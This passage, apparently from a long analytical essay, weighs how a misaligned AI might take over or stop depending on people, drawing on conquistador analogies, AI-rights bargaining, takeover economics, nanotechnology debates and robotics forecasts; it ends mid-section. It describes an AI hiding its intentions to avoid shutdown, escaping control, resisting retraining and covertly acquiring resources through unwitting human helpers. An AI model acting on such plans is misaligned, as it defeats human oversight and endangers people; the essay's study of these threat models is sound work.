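The conquistadors' equipment weakens the parallel. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were all new to the Aztecs and Incas, and Kokotajlo counts technology as one of two main explanations, along with skill in strategy and diplomacy. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he tentatively ranked armour first, then horses, steel weapons and guns, and gave himself a 20% chance of getting the whole order right. Cortés invented none of these, so by the definitions used here he was using existing technology, but it existed in Spain and not in Mexico. An AI that relied only on present human industry would draw on the same stock of weapons as its opponents.

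Afonso is the better precedent because his enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. But Kokotajlo judges that Portuguese ships, armour and cannons were somewhat better, and ships matter a lot in a campaign to capture ports.

Readers of the essay objected that Old World diseases accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the capital, and that it then struck his allies as well. The objection is stronger for Peru, where a plague and a civil war were under way before Pizarro arrived, but Afonso had no such help. Kokotajlo accepted that if disease did matter, the lesson would be that a small force with a moderate advantage can dominate a region in chaos. He has since read several histories of the conquests, and reports in *Lessons on AI Takeover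 from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hasn't changed.

Three successes cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo found Afonso because he wanted a third example. He argues that the first two were not lucky cases picked from many failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. Japan in the 1850s faced foreign fleets with far better ships and guns but kept its independence.

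Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' skill came from experience. Pizarro probably copied Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for over a century, while the people they attacked had never met anything of the kind. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, though Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that. Its opponents would also have some warning, because they would have read about Cortés.

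### Buying and seizing

When an AI buys a factory, it also gets staff and suppliers who have a reason to keep working, and the police will help protect the factory from theft. A seized factory comes with none of that, and its former owner will probably want it back. Seizing works best on things that are useful without anybody's cooperation, such as computing time or design files, and worst on organisations, whose value is mostly in what their people know and are willing to do.

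An AI needs money to buy things, and at present it also needs a human. The law treats an AI as its developer's property, so it can't own a factory or enforce a contract, even if it pays in advance and gets nothing. It has to find a person or company to hold things in their name, and they can keep the goods. These risks make buying less attractive to an AI than to a human with the same budget.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the law for this reason. They say humans and AI systems are now in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. An AI company has reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals overlap 40% with its own if it could have one with 80% overlap. Either step would stop the system from reaching its goal,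 so it has reason to resist, and each side knows the other's reasons.

A made-up example shows how trade could give two sides a reason to keep the peace. If both keep the peace, each gets 2. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is always better, so both attack and end up with 1. Suppose trade then adds 5 to each side's payoff, as long as both keep the peace. Peace is now worth 7, more than the 4 from a surprise attack, so a side that expects peace has no reason to attack. A side that expects an attack should still attack, since 1 is better than nothing. So trade makes peace possible, but each side must also believe that the other wants it.

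Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. They favor many small bargains over a single treaty, which they don't think would work because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. For example, people might give an AI some computing power for its own purposes in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would leave both sides better off, and a war would end the whole series. They don't think a right not to be switched off would be enough by itself, since it benefits one side only at the other's expense, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more capable. They also don't claim that contract rights would remove the danger.

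Matthew Barnett reaches a similar conclusion in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He expects AI agents with their own goals to appear before any AI is far beyond human ability, and he believes such agents could not take over the world by force. He argues that they would have less reason to deceive anyone if the law let them pursue their goals openly, and he thinks trying to keep them under strict control would make the risks worse.

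Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard bargaining model of war to explore why the two sides might fight anyway. Fighting is destructive, so two sides that agreed on who would win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Bargaining fails when they misjudge each other's strength or cannot trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely here, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and an AI's reasons are hard to read from its inner workings. A deal that suits an AI today may also no longer suit it once it is ten times as capable, and both sides can see that in advance.

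### Whether people would still have something to sell

The argument for trade assumes people will have something an AI wants. Salib and Goldstein think this will remain true for longer than most commentators expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 kilograms of zinc or 10 chip designs, while a person can produce 1 kilogram of zinc or a hundredth of a design. The AI is better at both. But to make a kilogram of zinc, the AI gives up a tenth of a design, while the person gives up only a hundredth. Both gain if the person makes the zinc and sells it to the AI at a price between the two.

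This may guarantee little. With the same numbers, the AI will never give more than a tenth of a design for a kilogram, so the person's hour can earn at most 1% of what the AI's hour is worth. If AI time becomes cheap enough, 1% of its price may not cover the person's food. The AI might also gain more from the land and electricity the person uses than from the person's work.

The LessWrong post *AGI and war* objects to the argument that the powerful nowadays usually prefer to trade with the powerless. According to the post, this preference exists because humans are currently the most valuable thing in the economy and receive most of the value of production. A war that kills them would destroy most of what the winner could hope to gain. An AI that could do the work itself would not face that loss.

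People often support the objection by pointing out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, the researcher Katja Grace (2023) disputes the details of this analogy. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or the outsides of tall buildings, and nobody can take that work from them by force. By her rough estimate, a colony of a million ants would cost about $5 a day in food and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. People don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would pay. AIs can talk to people, so they don't face this main obstacle to trade.

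Grace concedes that humans may at some point be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us if we could talk to them, because ants can do things that we can't. But she says nobody knows whether that will happen at the same time as AIs become very powerful. Even somebody with no useful skills can agree to move out of the way, which takes fewer resources than a fight. Dogs are a less comforting comparison, because people communicate with them quite well and have bred them to do what people want without paying them anything like a wage.

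### How far an AI would go in taking

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks what would restrain a misaligned superintelligence that wants resources for itself and cares nothing for people. In his example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. If people lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's protections one by one.

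First he makes the AI too strong to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals nearby. People can then move to a rival's territory, so the AI takes only part of their zinc in order to keep them. Next he removes the rivals. The AI still has a reason to hold back, because people who lose everything stop producing much. It will tax them instead of stripping them bare if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s),

where S is what it gets by taking everything once, T is the yearly tax, s is what it can take in each year after it has stripped people, and δ is the value it puts on next year's output compared with this year's. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI prefers to tax as long as δ is at least about 0.78.

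In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, so that there is nothing worth stealing. If the AI is patient enough, it then pays for zinc in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could therefore backfire.

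These limits on confiscation do not amount to fair dealing. An AI that taxes people never trades with them, because taxing is always more profitable. Thompson says the same logic covers slavery, in which the AI would feed and educate its slaves if that made them more productive. He regards this as protection against gratuitous cruelty, but the protection is weak. His last version also assumes that people can go on strike, although an AI strong enough to take everything might be able to force them to work.

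The result depends most on s. Thompson assumes that s is smaller than T, so an AI that takes everything people have will get less every year afterwards than it could have collected in tax. This holds only while the AI needs people to produce the zinc. If it could get 50 a year by running the mines with its own robots, it would do better to seize the mines, however patient it was. Thompson deals separately with a self-sufficient AI that has no use for what people own. He suggests that people could pay it to limit the harm it does them, if such a deal were easy enough to define and enforce. He doesn't explain what they would pay with, and an AI that needs nothing from them has little reason to accept.

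He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. But patience also makes research worthwhile, as the previous section showed. If the AI collecting 30 a year in tax spent 10 a year for five years developing those robots, the project would break even after seven and a half years. That doesn't count the 100 the AI could seize once it no longer needed the people it had been taxing.

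## Inventing a way around human industry

An AI that taxes people for their zinc, as in Thompson's example, has to wait for human mines and shipping, and the people who run them might stop working. An AI that buys or steals what it needs depends on people in other ways. A cloud company can close its account, a bank can freeze its money, and every purchase leaves a record that somebody may read.

The break-even formula can take account of the risk that owners withdraw what the AI is using. As before, the agent spends a share s of its budget for D years on a method m times as productive, and p is the chance that it gets to use that method. Let q be the chance that the existing method is still available by then. Inventing breaks even at

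T = D × (1 + s / (pm − q)).

When q is 1, this is the earlier formula, and a new method no better than the old one (m = 1) is never worth inventing. But suppose nobody can take the new method away (p = 1), while there is a 50% chance that the owners withdraw the old one. With the same four years of research at half the budget, inventing breaks even after 8 years, even though the new method is no more productive. An AI could therefore have reason to devise its own way of making chips just to avoid depending on somebody else's factory. It would still need the factory's owners to stay friendly or unaware of its plan until it had finished.

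Far better manufacturing methods may also remain undiscovered. Some bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour from simple materials, while no factory has ever built another factory without people. An AI would have little reason to wait for human suppliers if it could build a system that copied itself as fast as those bacteria and made as wide a range of products as factories do.

### Bostrom's takeover scenario

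Bostrom described the best-known scenario of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly good at helping them improve it. Eventually the AI does most of that work itself and rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people. It then makes a long-term plan while hiding its intentions so that nobody shuts it down, and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally it becomes capable enough to act openly.

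Before it starts to hide, the AI invents only software, which it can do on its developers' computers with their permission. While it is hiding, it needs access and time, and perhaps a small hidden project. New manufacturing technology matters most at the end, when people know what the AI is doing, because it lets the AI carry out its plan without their cooperation.

Bostrom gives his AI several "superpowers", including technology research and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could out-research the whole world would probably find a way around most obstacles, but the scenario assumes it has that ability. Salib argues that an AI may fear its own successor, which is one reason it might never become that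 capable.

Bostrom argues that we can predict the outcome without knowing the AI's exact methods, at least if it has no intellectual peers and nobody has put effective safety measures in place beforehand. The methods still affect how long the AI has to stay hidden and how much it has to do in that time.

### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology argument

Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons its author expects advanced AI to kill everyone. One of the first is that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a modest channel to the outside world would easily "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure." In his usual example, which involves nanotechnology, the AI gets onto the internet, orders custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories, and pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to do the manual work. This produces a crude first molecular-scale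 factory, which builds better machines, which multiply until they can kill everyone at once.

Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would find something at least as good. In an older version, which a reader quotes under titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the AI looks for the fastest way to gain power in the world and doesn't bother with "the digital counters that humans call money." The laboratories in the story are existing industry, however, and so is the person the AI hires. The AI still uses what humans have built, but for days or weeks instead of decades. (In the 2025 website answer described above, Yudkowsky and Soares let it rely on human infrastructure for longer.)

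The plan works only if machines of this kind are physically possible, the AI can work out how to build them with few experiments, the first steps need little equipment, and nobody notices in time to stop it.

### Whether such machines are possible

Living cells show that very small machines can copy themselves and build complicated structures. The dispute is about machines that are much stiffer, more precise and more versatile than cells. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed them in a 1991 thesis, with belts, gears and arms that would assemble products molecule by molecule. In the early 2000s the Nanofactory Collaboration set a long-term goal of building a factory from "diamondoid", strong, diamond-like materials.

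The physicist Richard Jones criticised such plans in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Two of the project's leaders, Freitas and Merkle (2008), replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, calling several of his points well-known "research challenges, not showstoppers." The problems may be solvable, but the list suggests that solving them will take work, and the collaboration did not get far with that.

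According to the essay by titotal, the pseudonym of a physicist who simulates matter at the nanoscale, the team planned to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. Almost everyone involved worked on theory. One of their papers simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Two such tools would tend to fuse if they met, and each could strip hydrogen atoms from the other. Even a tool working alone often pulled the carbon off again when it withdrew. The better of two designs failed in four out of five simulated attempts. A later paper claimed that this design worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

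Only one laboratory team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. The researchers could not reliably image the surface, so they could not have told whether they had placed an atom on it. Moriarty told titotal that silicon is much easier because researchers can repair a damaged instrument tip on the silicon itself, while with diamond they have to move the tip to a separate metal sample and back. His team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty also pointed out that 33 years after researchers first moved single atoms, nobody had used such instruments to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of research, diamond nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

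Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the rate of human research is the wrong measure, and asked whether a million superintelligences could do the work in a few years. He put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle at about 80%, while titotal put it at 10% at most. Both are about 95% sure that a self-replicating machine more impressive than ordinary life is possible if it can be made of any material, though titotal says he has no idea how much more impressive. Kokotajlo's wild guess was a 50% chance that something like a very powerful nanofactory would appear, and only a 5% chance that it would use diamondoid.

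Yudkowsky commented that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" and now preferred "covalently bonded", because the older word made people worry about the lack of any known way to assemble diamond. Allowing a wider range of materials makes the claim more likely to be true, but it may also make the machine less capable. Another commenter, Muireall, noted that much of the supposed advantage of diamondoid parts is that they are stiff enough to work predictably, atom by atom. Softer machines would behave more like cells, in which each step succeeds only some of the time and the whole needs constant repair. The LessWrong post *grey goo is unlikely* similarly objects that atom-by-atom control requires something very much like an enzyme, the kind of large, flexible molecule that cells already use.

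Readers on LessWrong then argued over whether disproving one example should weaken the broader prediction. Suppose somebody warns that a ship's boilers will explode, and an engineer shows that the boilers are fine. One reader thought the person should become at least slightly less sure that the ship will sink. Another answered that the real prediction was that someone would sabotage the ship, and the boilers were only one way to do it. Kokotajlo agreed with the second reader, arguing that people in the nineteenth century could have predicted aeroplanes without guessing how to build one.

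The failed example is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence could find some route to nanotechnology. It is stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that the route would be easy, because he chose that example as the one with the most detailed analysis.

### How far thinking can replace experiment

Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero as evidence that an AI could do without most experiments. After about a day of playing against itself, the program overtook everything humans had learned about the board game Go. He also recalls critics who asked how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes proteins fold into. He hears that question less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts many of those shapes well.

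However, the rules of Go are known exactly, so AlphaZero could play millions of games without laboratory equipment and score each one correctly. AlphaFold 2 saved people later experiments by learning from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. Nobody has a similar stock of data on assembling machines from individual atoms.

His more general argument is that a much smarter mind needs less evidence. He states the limit in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit on average, which is enough to rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely designs works. Testing them one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average, but 20 tests could be enough if each one split the remaining designs in half, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

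The gap between 500,000 and 20 shows how many tests good judgement might avoid. But most tests of a difficult machine fail, and an expected failure provides little information. A test with a 1% chance of success provides only about 0.08 bits on average, so the AI would need at least roughly 250 such tests. It can design more informative tests only if it can already predict fairly well what each design will do.

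Simulation is the obvious way to make those predictions. According to titotal, the equations of quantum mechanics are much too hard to solve exactly, and a good approximate simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. One reader replied that a patient, undetected AI could wait weeks or even months. Another saw a circular problem, because an AI might need far more computing power to design nanotechnology and need nanotechnology to get that computing power.

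AI has improved a great deal since titotal wrote, when it helped him mainly with code and grant applications. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* opens with OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 88 hours. But the columnist argues that such successes come where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. Curing cancer depends on experiments in living bodies, which take years to respond, and intelligence might improve the choice of experiments but can't speed up the response.

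The column's historical example is the race to fly. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River in 1903 because what worked in his small models failed at full size. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. A superintelligence might have needed fewer tests, but even a very good theorist would have wanted to run some.

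Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, makes the same distinction for AI agents. A programming tool returns detailed error messages within milliseconds, whereas an order placed with a laboratory through a hired contractor takes far longer. The most extreme predictions, in which nanotechnology follows almost immediately after the first capable AI, require the AI to succeed on its first attempt. If the AI passes through a stage where it could succeed only by trial and error, it will have to wait for deliveries between attempts.

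Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He writes elsewhere in *AGI ruin* that training an AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so it would have to transfer skills learned on other problems. He concludes that developers could not check beforehand how safely the AI would behave on such a task. But relying on transferred skills also means the AI would have had little practice at the hardest part of its plan.

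### Equipment and secrecy

The Manhattan Project shows the risk of planning only for the scientific part of a project. The News India Times column cites the historian Alex Wellerstein, who calculated that the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, took 4% of a budget of almost $2 billion. About 80% went to plants that made uranium and plutonium.

Self-copying machines might avoid that expense. If every machine makes one copy of itself per round, 30 rounds turn one machine into about a billion. The AI would need to supply only the first machine, along with the materials and energy for the rest. But it would have to develop that first machine, so the expense of development would replace the expense of building plants. A reader of titotal's essay asked why, if tiny self-copying machines were feasible, larger ones wouldn't be easier to build first. Larger ones would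 presumably be robots and factories, which need a great deal of ordinary equipment.

The molecular laboratories in Yudkowsky's story do exist and take orders from strangers. But titotal doubts that a first generation of biological machines would help much in building the second. A soft biological arm would still have to keep two tools from sticking together, and might well be worse at it than the computer-controlled instruments researchers already have.

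Secrecy makes every other step harder. titotal thinks a hidden project would run short of experiments, because an AI that hires people in a laboratory has to work at their pace, and one that replaces them first has to build an automated laboratory, which would also take people and probably several years. He therefore thinks humans would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if they look for it.

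Kokotajlo replied that he wasn't assuming secrecy, and that people who only carried out instructions would not slow superintelligences to a human pace. He thought a million superintelligences served by an obedient nation might build an automated laboratory in less than a year, and probably in no more than a few years. titotal asked whether nobody in that nation would warn anyone, and added that if the AIs could control people's minds, they would hardly need nanotechnology.

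That reply raises a problem for inventing technology as a way to gain power. AIs that already control a country could plausibly run a large, open research programme, but they would have gained that control by using what humans built. An AI without such power would have to do the research with a few hired helpers, so it could run far fewer experiments. Kokotajlo himself says that if nanotechnology took the AIs ten years or longer, they would probably have better ways of taking over.

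The number of experiments also determines how much equipment the AI needs and how many people might notice it. Twenty small orders could pass for ordinary business, but 20,000 would keep many laboratories busy, and some of their staff would wonder what they were making.

### Estimating how hard a technology is

Kokotajlo and titotal were both guessing at a quantity that nobody had estimated carefully. In July 2026, *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposed a better way to estimate it. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, wrote the essay for the institute's newsletter. It gives their own views, not necessarily the institute's.

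Ajeya Cotra thinks that a year or two after AIs begin to outnumber and outperform human researchers, the AIs will probably have developed things like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light. Denain and Ho split the argument for this into two claims. The first, which they find quite plausible, is that automating AI research would quickly produce AIs far better than human experts. The second is that enough such AIs could build these technologies within a couple of years, which is true only if a shortage of excellent workers is the main obstacle.

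Forecasters have studied the first claim closely and the second hardly at all. A nuclear weapon is presumably harder to develop than an axe, the essay notes, but few people have worked out how hard it would be to build nanotechnology or a Dyson sphere (a huge array of solar collectors around a star). They propose three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
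2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run, and what machinery they can use to act on the physical world.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Denain and Ho think most related work answers different questions. Economists estimate how AI might affect gross domestic product (GDP) growth, but even a hundredfold increase in GDP would not show whether anybody had invented a particular weapon. Other writers point out that fruit fly populations can double in days. This proves that some physical things can grow very fast, but Denain and Ho consider it weak evidence about machines.

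The closest precedent is exploratory engineering, in which researchers design a future technology in enough detail to check that the physics allows it. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used a 1980s probe design and a procedure for taking planets apart to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe. Denain and Ho want similar work that includes explicit assumptions about AI. The only public example they could think of is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size in weeks.

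They offer two successes in reply to critics who think the future is too uncertain for this. Arthur C. Clarke described a network of communication satellites about 19 years early, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives a rocket's final speed as its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. To reach Earth's escape speed of 11.2 km/s, a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen (with exhaust at about 4.4 km/s) must start almost 13 times as heavy as it ends, ignoring gravity and air resistance. With exhaust at 2 km/s, the ratio is about 270. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell, without launching anything, that liquid fuel might work and gunpowder would not.

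The essay acknowledges that it uses these examples because they worked, and that a list of all the failures might look much worse. The rocket equation showed that spaceflight was possible, but not that it would take 41 years. The third step is about how long development takes, which is harder to calculate.

Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho answer that it is enough to consider a billion AIs, each at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work. If those AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Economists reason the same way when they ask how AIs that only matched people would affect economic growth.

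This answer is stronger if the expert-level AIs would succeed than if they would fail, because smarter AIs might succeed where they failed. The authors claim only that a negative result would help identify what people disagree about. The answer also depends on the smarter AIs having at least the same laboratories, since a hidden superintelligence with three hired helpers might do worse than a billion experts with the whole world's equipment.

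Suppose a technology needs 500 successive rounds of work, and each round takes human researchers three weeks of thinking and three weeks in the laboratory.

| Assumption | Rounds | Thinking per round | Laboratory work per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 500 | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 58 years |
| AIs that think 100 times as fast | 500 | 5 hours | 3 weeks | 29 years |
| The same AIs, with faster laboratories | 500 | 5 hours | 1 week | 10 years |
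| The same AIs and laboratories, with better-chosen experiments | 100 | 5 hours | 1 week | 2 years |

Thinking 100 times as fast only halves the time. To get from 58 years to 2, the AIs must also speed up the laboratory and learn five times as much from each round. Speeding up the laboratory takes equipment, which a hidden AI would find hard to get. Yudkowsky expects superior intelligence to bring the gain in learning, but neither AlphaZero nor AlphaFold 2 shows how large that gain would be in a field with little data.

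Actual estimates have been slow to appear. The next four posts listed in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, through August 2026, covered other subjects. Quinn complained in November that philosophers of science still had no good way to measure the difficulty of different fields.

The closest thing to an example predates the essay and concerns a technology that companies already make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots manufacturers could produce if robots suddenly became able to do most of the manual work that people do. It bases the estimate on the history of comparable products, the time it takes to build factories and the supply of parts. A new control program could spread to existing robots almost immediately, but manufacturers would have to build any additional robots.

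## How long an AI would still need people

Before an AI could do without people, its machines would have to run power stations, mine raw materials and replace worn-out computers, as well as build robots. In a thought experiment in *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) counts an AI population as self-sufficient if, after a plague suddenly killed every human, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely using the chips, power plants, factories and robots it already had.

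The AIs would first have to keep themselves running. Parts fail all the time, so they would need robots to maintain the power system and the buildings that house their chips, and eventually to replace both. They would also have to grow, which they might at first do just by making their programs more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects such savings to run out, after which the AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power plants. Her definition sets no limit on growth except physics, so the AIs would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

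Cotra thinks all this would require science and technology far beyond anything humans have. By the end, the AIs might run on microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. An AI population might survive its first years without people by using mines and factories that people had designed, but in her view it could not keep growing without inventing new technology.

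An AI that is able to do people's work may still fail Cotra's test for self-sufficiency. Suppose an AI could run every power station in the world, but people still ran them. If those people died, the power might fail before the AI could build and deploy robots to replace them, so Cotra would not call it self-sufficient. She expects AI to be doing the work no more than a couple of years after it becomes able to, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work. She argues that the AI industry likes new technology and faces little regulation, and that AI companies could take over the work of any supplier that moved too slowly. She also expects a confusing period in which people still do a few scattered tasks and nobody knows how easily machines could replace them.

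### What would stop, and when

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI ruin* that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied on its blog that the AI would lose too, because in a society anything like today's, killing everybody would cut off its electricity and its supply of parts.

Without people, an AI would lose electricity first. People run the power stations, deliver their fuel and make the spare parts. In online arguments, people have guessed that the grid would collapse within days and that data centres would lose power within two weeks. Nobody has backed those guesses with an engineering study, but even if the power lasted much longer, that would not help an AI that needed years to learn to run a grid.

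The processors would fail next. AI Impacts estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. If a data centre had bought chips at a steady rate and each lasted six years, half would have failed three years after the last delivery, and all of them after six. Rooftop solar panels can last 25 to 30 years, so an AI with its own panels would probably run short of chips long before the panels wore out.

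Making new chips is the hardest thing for an AI to do without people. AI Impacts calls the supply chain for advanced GPUs one of the most complicated ever created. Each step depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, and much of the knowledge exists only in the minds of their engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship and experience. Other organisations have found this expertise difficult to copy, even when they could hire experts.

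### Ten years or fifty

Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026, is a discussion between her and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has spent years reporting on robots and self-driving cars. They both use her definition but arrive at very different dates. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

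The two forecasters share a definition, so the gap between ten years and fifty reflects what they expect to happen in factories and laboratories. Cotra wrote in a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that changing the definition of a milestone can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years.

#### Hands and brains

Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but these robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that their control software limits them more than their hardware does, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make robots useful without changing their hardware.

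Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. A robot can dance because a computer can work out the physics. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which a human hand judges with many touch sensors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the data to train a robot to do this because they don't have sensors that could record what a hand feels. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentioned a common reply that a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared, just as a self-driving car uses lidar and radar to make up for cameras that can't do everything an eye can. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem is cost, which tends to fall as production rises.

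Lee also raises the possibility that no machine of steel and plastic will ever match a human hand. Aeroplanes outperform birds in several respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Factories also can't make anything that heals as a cut finger does. Cotra concludes instead that if living tissue has such advantages, AIs might skip robots and go straight to small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee suspects that this nanotechnology route would also take decades.

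#### Repair and scale

Lee's second worry is upkeep. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Once production is steady, the number of robots at work equals the number made each year multiplied by the years each one lasts. A plant making a million robots a year, the planned size of Tesla's line in Fremont, would keep 10 million at work if each lasted ten years, but fewer than 20,000 if each lasted a week.

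Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. When he visited them at George Mason University in Virginia, six years before the debate, they worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why and suspects a mixture of maintenance, the engineering needed for reliability, and thin profit margins. Waymo's self-driving taxis took longer than he expected for a different reason. Their software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would handle 99.99%.

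Cotra asked Lee whether one should simply extend the trend if robots with good enough bodies existed and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that costs and output become predictable once manufacturing takes off. If companies made 10,000 robots in the first year, doubled their output each year, and no robot ever broke, there would be about 10 million robots after ten years. The number would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth.

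That is close to Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. So the two disagree less about how fast production can grow than about when that growth can start. Cotra thinks it may be possible already, since today's robots might only need better software. Lee's median of 50 years implies roughly 30 to 40 years before there is a robot good enough to mass-produce. Even if the growth started today, Cotra's ten years would be tight unless output more than doubled each year or the AIs could get by with about 10 million robots.

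#### Tacit knowledge and general-purpose robots

Tacit knowledge is know-how that workers have but haven't written down. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

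Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of this work, because automating it is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee is not sure that automating it would be very profitable. He guesses that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks, so the remaining staff are there for repairs, often at night, and need very specific knowledge. Replacing them would save their wages but might not make the plant run much faster. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and Collier adds that plans to build plants in America keep running into a shortage of trained workers. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but he thinks the shortage may come from tacit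 knowledge being hard to transfer, which would also make the work hard to automate.

Both answers may be right about the chip plants but leave out most of the economy. Collier pointed out that thousands of upstream components go into the machines, and that few companies have much reason to train an AI on any one of them. Cotra's solution is general-purpose robotics. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with special methods, but AI systems learned coding, conversation and essay writing together once developers trained them on a very broad range of text. She expects physical work to follow the same path, with a single kind of system learning mining, construction and repair. Her forecast relies heavily on that comparison, but people had written an enormous amount of text before anyone trained an AI on it, and no comparable record of skilled manual work exists.

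Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines with a person working beside them. A robot bolted to a factory floor can do most of a task if somebody brings it the parts, and it is cheaper and tougher than a robot that walks. If Lee is right, automation could spread for decades while people are still needed.

### How few people would be enough

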